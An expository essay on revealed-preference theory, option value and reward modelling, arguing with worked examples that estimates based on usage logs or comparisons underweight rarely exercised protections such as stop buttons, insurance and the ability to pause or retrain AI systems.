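# Why revealed-preference inference underweights rarely exercised protective options

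## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Revealed preference is a way of working out what people value from the choices they make. Economists developed it to study shoppers, and machine-learning researchers now use closely related methods to teach AI systems what people want. The method can undervalue safeguards that people rarely use. Suppose a factory machine has a stop button, and after a year the log of presses is empty. The factory would still keep the button, despite the cost of inspecting and maintaining it, because pressing it could prevent harm. The log contains no example of that benefit, so an estimate based only on use would treat the button as worthless. Insurance policies, emergency brakes and the arrangements by which people can shut down or retrain an AI system are also rarely used.

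### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the theory of revealed preference in *Economica* in 1938. Economists had long explained demand by utility, a measure of satisfaction that no one can observe, and he complained that even the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed to build the theory on purchases instead, because they can be observed. According to Isaac's lecture notes, by 1947 Samuelson allowed that an approach starting from demand and one starting from preferences could complement each other.

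In the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an alternative X is "at least as good as" Y if the person chose X from some set that also contained Y. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, apply the idea to a market, where a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more reveals a preference for the first. A household that spends 40 on a basket when it could have had a different basket for 35 has ranked the first at least as high as the second. Samuelson's weak axiom adds a test of consistency, which is that a consumer who reveals a preference for x over y should not elsewhere reveal one for y over x. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to chains of choices, so that someone who reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z should not reveal one for z over x.

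Both men assumed that the economist can see a consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, but real records are finite. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record passes a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's test, at least one utility function fits it. However, many different functions can fit the same few purchases, and for protection this loss of information may be severe. A full demand function for insurance would include the price at which a person gives the insurance up, while a finite record includes that price only if an insurer happened to charge it.

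Every inference of this kind also depends on the menu, the set of alternatives open to the person at the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home. Although he never chose the cocaine, its presence on the menu reversed his ranking of tea and home, presumably because he learned something from the offer about the evening ahead. A ranking inferred from one menu may therefore not hold for another, even when the person's tastes have not changed.

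A choice also depends on beliefs, so it reveals a ranking only if we know what the chooser expected each option to lead to. An operator who thinks a fault is impossible may decline a stop button even though he cares about accidents. Some philosophers take this as a reason not to equate preference with choice at all. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the theorist must consult the agent's beliefs when describing the options, but can still treat preference as a matter of behaviour. On this reading, the operator chose between two machines he believed were equally safe, one cheap and one expensive.

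Another objection, more directly relevant to protection, is that people seem to have preferences between things they never get to choose between, such as which of two lottery prizes they win. Most train passengers have never decided whether their carriage should have an emergency brake, but it would be odd to conclude that they have no view on it.

### The noisy version used in machine learning

Real people make slips, and a theory that demands perfect consistency will soon find a record that violates it. Machine learning therefore uses a probabilistic version. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, state it in a form that covers many kinds of human behaviour:

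P(c) ∝ exp(β·r(c))

Here c is one alternative on the menu, and r(c) is its reward, a number for how good it is by the person's own standards. β describes how reliably the person picks the better alternative. Dividing by the sum of exp(β·r) over the menu makes the probabilities add up to one. If two alternatives differ by one unit of reward, the person picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, about 73% when β is 1, and about 95% when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the mistakes vanish, and we can infer from each choice, as Samuelson did, that the chosen alternative has at least as much reward as everything else on the menu.

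To infer a reward function from behaviour, the researcher uses the formula in reverse. They start with a prior, which specifies how plausible each reward function is before any data come in, and then shift probability towards the functions that make the observed choices likely. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally probable at the start, and β is 1. In the first, A is better than B by one unit, and in the second, A is worse than B by one unit. A single choice of A over B moves the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first candidate, and three such choices move them to about 20 to 1. If the difference in reward between C and D is the same under both candidates, however, no number of choices between C and D will change the odds.

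Two techniques apply this idea. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) defines it, infers a reward function for which a person's demonstrations are optimal. The menu is everything the person could have demonstrated instead. Reward models are learned from comparisons. People pick the better of two outputs from an AI system, such as two robot movements or two chatbot answers. Researchers fit a model, often a neural network, that scores the preferred output higher as far as possible, and developers can then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. With only two alternatives, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It is still used in safety work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes recent attempts to infer from human comparisons which constraints a system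 must respect, partly because comparisons cost less to collect than detailed expert demonstrations.

Jeon and colleagues treat pressing an off switch as a choice between two options, pressing it or doing nothing. Pressing stands for whatever the robot did up to that moment followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The person is never shown these options, so the researcher has to reconstruct them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong reconstruction can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. A researcher working from a usage log can easily make this error, because each run involved a decision about whether to stop that run, but none involved a decision about whether the machine should have a stop button.

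### Holding a protective option and exercising it

A protective option is a way to prevent or limit a loss. People spend money or effort to keep it available, but use it only if a rare danger arises. Holding the option means keeping it available, and exercising it means using it, such as by claiming on insurance, or by pulling a brake or pressing a button in an emergency. Its option value is the value of having it available, even if nobody ever exercises it, though economists also use the term more narrowly.

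In an invented example that illustrates the difference, each run of a machine is worth 1 unit. One run in 10,000 has a fault, which causes a loss of 50,000 units unless someone stops the machine. Keeping the stop button available reduces the value of each run by 0.5 units. The overseer, the person entitled to stop the machine, always presses the button in time when there is a fault and never presses it otherwise.

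| | Ordinary run (9,999 in 10,000) | Run with a fault (1 in 10,000) | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine without a stop | 1 | −49,999 | −4 |
| Machine with a stop | 0.5 | −0.5 | about 0.5 |

The stop prevents a loss of 50,000 units once in 10,000 runs, an average of 5 units a run. It costs 0.5 units a run, so the net gain is 4.5. (A stopped run also forfeits the 1 unit it would have earned, but averaged over 10,000 runs this is negligible.) The figure of 4.5 assumes that the machine will run either way. Without the stop, the machine loses 4 units a run on average, so an owner who could leave it idle would never run it. For that owner, the stop is worth only the average profit of 0.5 units a run that it makes possible.

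In 9,999 runs out of 10,000, the owner of the machine with a stop is half a unit worse off than the owner of the machine without one. A machine that makes one run an hour makes 8,760 runs in a year and has about a 42% chance of finishing the year without a fault. Ex post, the accounts for such a year show 4,380 units spent on the stop and nothing saved by it. The stop was still worth ten times what it cost ex ante, because the expected loss without it was 43,800 units.

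The overseer made no mistakes during that year. Pressing the button in an ordinary run would throw away 1 unit for no benefit, so each time she leaves it alone, an observer can correctly infer that she prefers finishing a sound run to stopping it. But the observer would be wrong to treat her 8,760 decisions not to use the stop as 8,760 pieces of evidence that having it is worth little to her, because a person who values the stop at 4.5 units a run and a person who would gladly be rid of it would both leave the button alone in every one of those runs.

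The log of presses cannot reveal the 4.5 units in a year without faults. A choice could reveal them only if the person were offered the machine both with and without its stop, at different prices, and knew roughly what the danger was.

When the record contains no such choices, it can be hard to estimate how much people want to avoid an outcome. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, found that IRL has trouble telling a catastrophic outcome, such as injuring a human, from a merely undesirable one, because many different reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. An expert who never injures anyone behaves much the same whether an injury counts for ten units or ten thousand. The researchers partly solved this by adding signals of carefulness to the data. People become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible, so IRL could then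 separate the two kinds of outcome. The frequency of a bad event therefore need not be the only evidence of how bad it is.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reports a similar gap in reward models. In a simulated navigation task, some models learned only from states the agent had visited. Because the agent tended not to visit unsafe states during training, these models learned nothing about them, and the agent crashed frequently once deployed. A model that learned from a user's judgments of hypothetical behaviour correctly identified every unsafe state, although the agent had never entered one. The task was small and two-dimensional, and it concerned dangerous places rather than ways to escape them, but it shows that missing cases can do practical harm and that asking about them directly can help. Neither experiment settles whether the estimated value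 of a protective option would be too low, too high or unknown.

This problem may also affect the AI systems that people now train. Reward models for chatbots learn largely from comparisons of ordinary answers, few of which concern pausing or retraining the system that wrote them. A reward model trained on such comparisons might undervalue an overseer's ability to do either, or it might contain no usable estimate of that value at all.

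## The value of holding an option apart from using it

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when they asked which parks and hospitals were worth keeping open. The usual test compared a facility's costs with what its users would pay. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that relying on this test can lead to closing a facility that is worth its cost, because people who never end up using it may still be willing to pay for the option.

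### Parks, hospitals and fire engines

*The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson, 1980) recounts Weisbrod's example of a privately owned park with something unique in it, such as the giant trees of Sequoia National Park. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay. If ticket sales still fall short of costs, the standard advice is to close the park. But some people who are not visiting now might want to visit one day, and they would pay to keep that possibility. The owner cannot collect from them, since the park stays available to them whether they pay or not. Weisbrod thought the calculation should count what these people would pay, "including those who, in fact, will not become consumers", and that this could justify a public subsidy. He made the same case for hospitals and urban transit.

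He believed that this kind of demand exists for all goods but matters only for those that people buy rarely and unpredictably, that they cannot store, and that would be very expensive to start producing again once a supplier had stopped. An emergency ward fits this description well because surgery cannot be stored, and a hospital that closed last year cannot reopen in time to treat someone hurt in a car crash.

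The economist Millard Long objected in 1967 that the cost of restarting was irrelevant and that the good's lack of a close substitute was what mattered. Reiling and Anderson keep both conditions. Long also suspected double counting. When people pay in advance for access to a park, he argued, they are paying for the consumer's surplus they expect from visiting, which is the difference between what a visit is worth to them and what it costs them. Adding the payment to that surplus would then count the same benefit twice.

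In *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, Zeckhauser (1969) moved the discussion from parks to protection. He pointed out that people can't predict their demand for a fire service without knowing whether their house will catch fire, or their need for an emergency room without knowing whether they will have an accident. His example is a town of 100 identical households. Each has a $10,000 house and $10,000 in other wealth, and exactly one house burns down every year. For $12,000 a year, the town can rent a fire engine that puts out any fire instantly.

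The household whose house catches fire would pay up to $10,000 for the engine at that moment. Since there is only one fire a year, user fees cannot cover the rent, and the standard test tells the town to do without. However, the households dislike risk. Zeckhauser represents this by letting utility be the logarithm of wealth, so that losing a dollar hurts more the less one has. Without the engine, each household faces a 1% chance of ending the year with $10,000 rather than $20,000. The certain amount x that would be just as good as this gamble satisfies:

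log x = 0.99 log 20,000 + 0.01 log 10,000

This gives x = $19,861.85, so each household would pay up to $138.15 a year to get rid of the risk. Together the 100 households would pay up to $13,815, which is more than the rent. At the end of the year, 99 of them will have paid for an engine they did not use.

Zeckhauser nevertheless disagreed with Weisbrod about the park. If the household with the fire had to pay the full $10,000 when the engine arrived, it would lose $10,000 with or without the engine, so it would pay nothing in advance for access. Likewise, people would pay nothing in advance for access to a park that charges each visitor the full value of the visit. The value of holding an option therefore depends on the terms for exercising it, and the engine is worth $138.15 to a household only because calling it is free.

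The engine's value also depends on what else is available. The figure of $138.15 compares the engine with no protection at all. If the households can instead agree to share all fire losses equally, each pays $100 a year, which is better than paying $120 for a share of the engine. Sharing losses would fail, though, if fires always spread to the whole town, burning every house one year in 100 and none in other years. Every household would then need compensation at the same time, with no unaffected neighbours to pay it, and the engine would again be worth renting.

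### Option price, option value and quasi-option value

Zeckhauser called the $138.15 an "option value". Later economists call this quantity an option price and use "option value" for a narrower one. A third quantity has a similar name. Zeckhauser's town can illustrate how the three differ.

| Quantity | Definition | Amount per household |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit from use | The chance of needing the engine, times what it is worth when needed | $100 |
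| Option price | The most the household would pay ex ante to have the engine available | $138.15 |
| Option value in the narrow sense | Option price minus expected benefit from use | $38.15 |
| Quasi-option value | The gain from being able to learn more before an irreversible act | $40, under the assumptions below |

Long's suspicion was partly right. Of the $138.15 that a household would pay, $100 is the surplus it expects from using the engine, and an analyst who added the two figures would count that $100 twice. The household would pay the remaining $38.15 for certainty.

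In 1971, Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman argued that this extra amount is always positive for people who dislike risk. Richard Schmalensee showed a year later that it can also be negative, and Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, set out to reconcile the two results. To see how it can be negative, suppose a household is equally likely to have $20,000 in a good year or $5,000 in a bad one. It keeps a boat only in good years, when a storm will do $1,000 of damage unless the household has reserved a safe mooring. The expected benefit of the mooring is $500. With the same logarithmic utility, the household would pay only about $202 for it in advance, because it would have to pay in bad years too, when money is scarce and there is no boat to protect. The option value in the narrow sense is about −$298, although the mooring is still worth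 having at a low enough price.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value does not depend on people disliking risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed a similar idea the same year.

Suppose that households in the fire-engine town now care only about average gains and losses. The engine costs each household $120 a year to keep, and if the town sells it, the town can never get another. Each house has a 1% chance of fire this year. A wiring survey at the end of the year will show whether next year's chance is 2% or zero, which for now seem equally likely. The engine's expected benefit is $100 per household in each year, so a town that had to decide for both years today would sell it and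 save each household $20 a year. If the town keeps the engine until the survey is done, each household loses $20 this year. Next year, each household has an even chance of gaining $80, because the engine will be worth $200 to it if the wiring is bad, and the town can sell the engine if the wiring is sound. Waiting therefore gains each household $20 on average. Without the survey, keeping the engine this year would lose $20, so the chance to learn adds $40.

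Of these quantities, option price comes closest to the value of holding a protective option. *Option Price and Option Value*, a chapter in a textbook on cost–benefit analysis, says that economists now generally regard it as the correct measure in theory, although analysts usually calculate expected surplus in practice. Reiling and Anderson report that Schmalensee recommended expected surplus as the best available approximation. The economist Peter Bohm replied that nobody knows how likely each consumer is to want the good, which the calculation of expected surplus requires, but that selling rights of access or interviewing people could give an imperfect estimate of option price. If Bohm is right, a researcher should look for occasions when people decide whether to have the protection, because the number of times they use it is only part of the information needed to calculate expected surplus.

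### Choosing a menu before choosing from it

The economist David Kreps modeled such decisions in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which studies people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. In his account, a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. Two menus combined may be strictly better than either one alone, which would make no sense if the person already knew what she would pick. Someone certain to order steak gains nothing when the restaurant adds salad. Someone who prefers the restaurant with both behaves as if she is uncertain about what she will want.

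A later version of the model by Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini, which Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, build on, gives the value of a menu A as:

V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max U(p, s)

Here, s is a state, a situation that could determine what the person wants later, and μ(s) is how likely she thinks it is. U(p, s) is the utility of item p in that state. She expects to learn the state and then pick the best item on the menu, so the formula takes the maximum utility in each state and then averages over states.

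Health insurance is an example. *A Behavioral Option Value Model of Consumer Product Set Choice* (Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert, 2024) describes people choosing between insurance networks that cover different hospitals, before they know which illness they will have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member has a 99% chance of needing ordinary treatment and a 1% chance of needing treatment for a rare disease. A general hospital is worth 10 units to her in the ordinary case and nothing in the rare one. A specialist hospital is worth 2 units in the ordinary case and 100 in the rare one.

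A network with only the general hospital is worth 9.9 units to her, one with only the specialist is worth 2.98, and one with both is worth 10.9. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1 unit to add the specialist to a network that already has the general hospital. But if we watch only her choice of hospital, we will most likely see her go to the general one. That choice shows which hospital was better for her that day, but not what the specialist adds to her network. We can learn that only from her choice between networks, which she can make while healthy.

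People may not weigh such benefits the way the formula assumes. Gorji and colleagues split the value of a set of products into the value of the item a person would pick now and the gain from being able to pick later, once the situation is known. In four experiments, consumers gave this gain more weight than they should under the standard model, although the researchers had considered that people might ignore it because it is complicated to work out. An observer who inferred the value of flexibility from those choices would overestimate it. The experiments concerned consumer products, so they do not show that people overvalue protection against disasters, but they suggest that choices between menus can lead observers to overestimate the value of flexibility as well as underestimate it.

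### Separating likelihood from stakes

Even a sensible choice between networks does not show how likely a member thinks she is to need the specialist hospital, or how much she would gain from it if she did. If she would give up exactly 1 unit to add the hospital, she might think she has a 1% chance of needing it and would then gain 100 units, or a 10% chance and would then gain 10 units. Ahn and Sarver explain that choices between menus cannot distinguish these cases, because the formula contains only the product of likelihood and utility. Observing more choices between menus does not help, since any change in the likelihood of a state can be offset by rescaling the utilities in that state.

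Later choices from the menu have the reverse limitation. A long record of hospital visits shows that the member needs the specialist 1% of the time, but not whether the specialist is worth 100 units or 5 to her when she has the rare disease, since she would see the specialist at either value.

Ahn and Sarver proved that the two kinds of data together settle both questions. The visits give the likelihood of each state, and the choices between menus then give the size of the benefit. In the example, a 1% chance and a willingness to give up 1 unit imply a benefit of 100. The combined data identify the probabilities exactly and the differences in utility up to one unit of measurement shared across states, so we can compare how much a choice matters in one state with how much it matters in another. This result holds only if the person correctly anticipates what she will later want.

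Two conditions on behaviour express this correct anticipation. If adding an item makes a menu strictly better for someone, she must choose that item with positive probability. If she sometimes chooses an item for a reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu better.

A valuable item must have a positive probability of being chosen, but a finite record can easily miss such an item. The log of the machine's fault-free year shows no use of the stop button, but that doesn't make the button worthless. The theory would treat the specialist hospital as worthless only if she were certain never to need it, or if it would help her no more than the general hospital when she did.

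Even an option with no chance of being used may have value. Zeckhauser tells a story that the economist Thomas Schelling suggested to him, about a seriously ill man who does not know whether he can still get life insurance. He asks his wife to find out and to buy a policy if possible. If no insurer will take him, she may still do him good by convincing him that he is insured, because he gains peace of mind from a policy that does not exist. Ahn and Sarver's condition rules out benefits of this kind, and they leave for later work the case of people who want options they will never choose. A person's willingness to pay for protection may therefore include the value of reassurance, and an analyst who wants only the value of the harm prevented would have to separate the two.

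Someone may also fail to anticipate a danger at all. Suppose the member has never heard of the rare disease when she chooses her network. She would give up nothing to include the specialist hospital, but if it is included, she will go there when she falls ill. Ahn and Sarver show that an observer can detect this oversight, because she later uses a hospital that she would have given up nothing to include. The record of visits then gives the probability of the disease but not the size of the benefit, since she never traded that benefit off against anything when choosing her network. Ahn and Sarver also warn that people learn from a surprise. After her first visit, she may want a different network, in which case her earlier and later choices no longer express the same preferences.

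For very rare dangers, waiting for enough uses to estimate a probability may be impractical, but other assumptions can replace some of the data. Sadowski (2013) considers the case where an observer can also see some of the uncertain events. Ahn and Sarver also mention an approach that assumes money is equally useful in every state. Under that assumption, an insurer could learn the member's beliefs by varying the fee for a visit to the specialist. If she thinks she has a 1% chance of needing the visit, each extra dollar on the fee should reduce what she will pay in advance for access by one cent. The insurer could then infer both the likelihood and the stakes before anyone fell ill. But money is often worth more or less to people in an emergency, and the estimate would be wrong to that extent.

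### A premium, a seat belt, a kill switch and a brake

Ordinary protective options differ in whether anyone observes a choice about holding them. When a person buys insurance voluntarily, an observer can see her choice when she pays the premium. If a household in Zeckhauser's town buys full cover for $130, the cover is worth at least $130 to it, given the risk it believes it faces. If it would refuse the same cover at $140, its option price is between $130 and $140. An observer can draw both inferences even if there is never a fire. The purchase is weaker evidence if a mortgage lender required it, because the household may have paid only to get the loan.

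When the law requires cars to have seat belts, a driver cannot choose a cheaper car without one, so her purchase does not reveal whether she values having the belt. Legislators made that choice, but it reflects their judgment about drivers in general and perhaps about the cost of injuries to everyone else. The driver still decides on each trip whether to fasten the belt, and so whether to have protection ready in case of a crash, but the law affects this choice too. If she would pay two cents to avoid the nuisance of fastening the belt and the expected fine for leaving it off is five cents, she will fasten it even if she thinks it is useless. Her behaviour would reveal more if there were no fine, or if she left the belt off despite one.

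When a manufacturer installs a kill switch by default at no extra charge, the buyer makes no observed choice about holding it. A buyer who would have paid a great deal for the switch and a buyer who has never noticed it leave the same record. If the buyer knows about the switch and could easily disable it, leaving it in place shows only that it isn't enough of a nuisance to justify the effort of disabling it. This sets a lower limit on the switch's value that is close to zero or slightly below. The switch could be worth any amount above that limit, so the limit is not an estimate of its value.

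An owner who pays to remove a brake is choosing not to hold the protection, and that choice is evidence against the value of having it. Suppose the brake costs her $50 a year in lost output, and she pays $30 to remove it for a year. If she understood the risk, the protection was worth at most $20 to her that year, since otherwise she would have kept the brake. A low estimate may then be correct, but it could mislead if she wrongly believed that the machine never jams. And if the brake mainly protects her workers, her choice shows what their safety is worth to her, which may be much less than it is worth to them.

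The household that buys insurance and the owner who removes her brake both reveal something about the value of protection, even if no emergency occurs. Revealed preference can therefore provide evidence of this value, as long as the observed choices include some about whether to hold the protection. An observer who sees only when people use it learns almost nothing about its value, however long the record. When a household pays a $500 call-out fee for the fire service, the observer learns that the household expected the fire to do at least $500 of damage, but not whether it expected to lose a shed or the whole house.

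## How estimates behave when the deciding cases are rare

A statistical method will usually produce an estimate of what a protective option is worth, even when the record contains little evidence about it. Whether that estimate is too low, too high or merely uncertain depends on what the record lacks. The record may contain no dangerous cases, or only a handful. It may also contain many, which all show that people want to avoid the danger but not how strongly.

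### A thousand runs without a fault

In the machine example, one run in 10,000 has a fault, an unstopped fault costs 50,000 units, and the stop costs 0.5 units a run. Suppose an analyst knows the size of the loss but not the fault rate, and has a log of 1,000 runs. The chance that the log contains no fault is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. If it contains none, the simplest estimate of the fault rate, faults divided by runs, is zero, and the stop appears to prevent no losses.

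A better question is which fault rates the log rules out. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs in a row without a fault is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 1,000 runs the bound is about 0.003, and for any large n it is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule of three to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications in a series of operations. With few cases the bound is very loose. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives an example in which seven patients in a row keep their hearing during a treatment. Even at 90% confidence, the researcher can conclude only that the treatment damages the hearing of fewer than 31% of patients.

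For the machine, the bound means that the fault rate could be anywhere from zero to 3 in 1,000 runs. At 50,000 units a fault, the stop could be preventing an average loss of 0 to 150 units a run. It is worth keeping if it prevents more than 0.5. The true figure is 5, but the range from the log includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the log isn't enough to decide whether to keep the stop.

The stop breaks even at a fault rate of 1 in 100,000, and the upper bound on the rate falls to that level after 300,000 logged runs without a fault. An owner with such a log would have good reason to remove the stop, provided that the loss from a fault is 50,000 units and that future runs resemble past ones. At the true rate, however, a log of that length would contain about 30 faults.

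The simple estimate is usually too low, though it is unbiased in the statistician's sense. Imagine 100 factory owners who each keep a log of 1,000 runs. About 90 of them record no fault and estimate the stop's benefit at zero. Most of the others record exactly one, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 1,000 and a benefit of 50 units a run, ten times too high. The average estimate over many such factories is 5 units, which is correct. But if each owner acts on their own log, about 90 out of 100 will remove a stop worth ten times its cost. Pooling the logs would help, because 100,000 runs would contain about 10 faults.

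An analyst can also use a prior, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the estimate then depends strongly on which prior is chosen. In their main example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none has a serious reaction, while the old agent caused serious reactions in about 0.15% of patients. The simple estimate for the new agent is zero, and the upper bound is 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. A prior centred on the old agent's record gives an average estimate of 0.022%.

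Statisticians often try to avoid this dependence by choosing a prior that is supposed to express ignorance. Winkler and his co-authors found that several such priors give very different estimates when the event has not yet occurred. For the machine's 1,000 runs, a uniform prior, which treats every fault rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, gives the stop an average benefit of about 50 units a run. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 25, and a third gives zero. An engineer who had seen two faults in 20,000 runs of similar machines, and counted those runs equally with the new ones, would get about 4.8. Her estimate is the best of the four because she used relevant experience, nearly all of it from outside the log.

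Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate also causes problems. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the analyst assumes that the test never gives a false positive, the baby certainly has the disorder. If the analyst uses the rule of three for the false positive rate, the probability is 1.8%. With the prior that Winkler and colleagues settled on after consulting medical experts, it is 5.3%. A cautious estimate of the test's error rate can therefore understate the baby's risk. Likewise, an owner who valued the stop at the upper bound of 150 units might spend 100 units a run on it, when its true benefit is 5 and the money could have bought other protection. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects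 that never appeared in trials, which can make some of them look more frequent than they are.

The form of the model may also create false confidence. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* compared several methods for studies in which nobody in the treated group had the event. In one common kind of Bayesian regression, a risk of zero corresponds to a coefficient of minus infinity, so the lower the coefficient, the better it fits the data. The resulting intervals were very narrow and close to zero. A Bayesian method that modeled proportions directly did not have this problem.

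### A few comparisons and a prior

Now suppose the analyst has a little direct evidence. A panel of people compares pairs of plans for running the machine, and in a few pairs the plans are identical except that one keeps the stop connected. Let θ be the weight of this feature, meaning the reward it adds to a plan. In the noisy choice model, with β set to 1, a panellist prefers the protective plan with probability:

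σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

If θ is 5, the protective plan should win 99.3% of the time.

The analyst starts with a normal prior for θ, with mean 0 and variance 1, and estimates θ by its most plausible value given the data. If the protective plan wins w comparisons out of n, this is the value that maximises:

w·log σ(θ) + (n − w)·log(1 − σ(θ)) − θ²/2

The first two terms measure how well θ fits the panel's choices. The last comes from the prior and penalises any departure from zero. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives:

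w − n·σ(θ) = θ

The left side is the number of wins beyond what θ predicts, and the estimate is the value of θ that equals this surplus. After a single win, the equation becomes 1 − σ(θ) = θ, which gives an estimate of about 0.40. After 100 comparisons with the expected 99.3 wins, the estimate is about 3.2, still well below the true value of 5. The table shows how the estimate changes with more comparisons and with other priors of the same variance. The row for a single comparison assumes the protective plan wins, and every other row assumes the expected number of wins.

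| Comparisons involving the stop | Estimate, prior mean 0 | Estimate, prior mean 5 | Estimate, prior mean 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

This pull towards the prior is called shrinkage. It lowers the estimate only when the prior mean is below the true value. A prior mean of 8 makes the stop look more valuable than it is, and 100 comparisons do little to correct that. When the deciding cases are rare, the estimate stays close to the prior mean, which analysts usually set at zero.

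Shrinkage can also rank features in the wrong order. Suppose the panel judges 10,000 pairs, of which 9,999 differ only in how neatly someone has written up the plan and one differs only in the stop. If neatness has a true weight of 0.5, its estimate will be very close to 0.5. The stop has a true weight of 5 but an estimate of 0.40, so it seems to matter less than neatness.

Without a prior, the method overestimates θ instead. After one win and no losses, every increase in θ makes the data slightly more likely, so the best-fitting value is infinite. *Robust model-based estimation for binary outcomes in genomics studies* (2021) describes how ordinary software then produces larger and larger estimates while the fit barely improves. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) gives an example from basketball. By early December 2014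 the Philadelphia 76ers had lost every game of the season, and a plot of the teams' estimated abilities had to leave them out. The paper proposes a penalty based on the Jeffreys prior, which keeps estimates finite. With that penalty, one win for the protective plan gives a weight of about 1.1. The same single comparison can produce an estimate of 0.40, 1.1 or infinity, depending on a technical choice unrelated to stops.

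Infinite estimates can occur even when the dataset isn't tiny. When θ is 5, the protective plan has about a 51% chance of winning all 100 of 100 comparisons. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a related and common failure of reward models, in which predicted preferences drift towards complete certainty. Its remedy is also a term that restrains the estimates. Developers therefore have good reasons to use shrinkage, and dropping it would not make estimates for rare features reliable.

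### Outcomes too bad to tell apart

More comparisons eventually overcome a poor prior, but they may still not show how bad an outcome is. A weight of 5 predicts that the protective plan wins 99.33% of comparisons, and a weight of 10 predicts 99.995%. After 100 straight wins, the odds favour the higher weight by less than 2 to 1, and reaching 20 to 1 would take about 450. This is saturation, where nearly everyone already prefers to avoid the outcome, so making it worse hardly changes what they choose.

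Human slips make saturation worse. Suppose one answer in 200 is a slip that has nothing to do with the plans. Even an outcome that everyone would do anything to avoid loses only 99.5% of its comparisons, so a model that does not account for slips gives it a weight of about 5.3. More data will not raise this ceiling, because the slips continue at the same rate, so the underestimate is a true bias, unlike the one in the factory logs.

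The size of an estimated weight depends heavily on such assumptions about error. The logistic model can convert the frequency of surprising answers into a strength of preference only because it assumes a particular pattern of errors. *Time will tell* (2018) shows that without some assumption about error, economists may be unable to recover preferences even from rich choice data.

The value of protection depends on how bad the danger is, not just on whether it is bad. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) illustrates this with an AI system choosing between a safe action that is always mediocre and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. To choose well, the system needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, which a record of people's preferred outcomes does not show. In the machine example, everyone on the panel would rather stop a run than let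 a fault happen, whether the fault loses 50 units or 50,000. At one fault in 10,000 runs, stopping is worthwhile only if a fault loses more than 5,000 units. The panel can unanimously prefer a stopped run to a fault without showing whether the loss exceeds that threshold.

A different question can show how much people value avoiding an unstopped fault. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes mathematically that people should compare items fairly close in reward, because lopsided comparisons make the estimated difference unstable. Few ordinary things are about as bad as a catastrophe, but a small chance of one may be comparable to an ordinary cost. The panel could choose between paying a certain amount on every run to keep the stop available and accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unstopped fault. If they switch from paying to accepting the risk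 when the price passes 5 units, they value avoiding the fault at 50,000 units. This choice is about keeping the stop available, so it recovers the magnitude that choices about using the stop leave out. The method assumes that people can reason sensibly about a chance of 1 in 10,000.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only comparisons between responses can reliably find the model people would most prefer, because it cannot weigh a corrected error on one prompt against a better style on another. To measure strength of preference directly, they collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better responses. Models trained with these judgments prioritized more important improvements and did better on general benchmarks. The same reasoning applies to the trade-off between protection and convenience, although general benchmarks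 do not test that trade-off.

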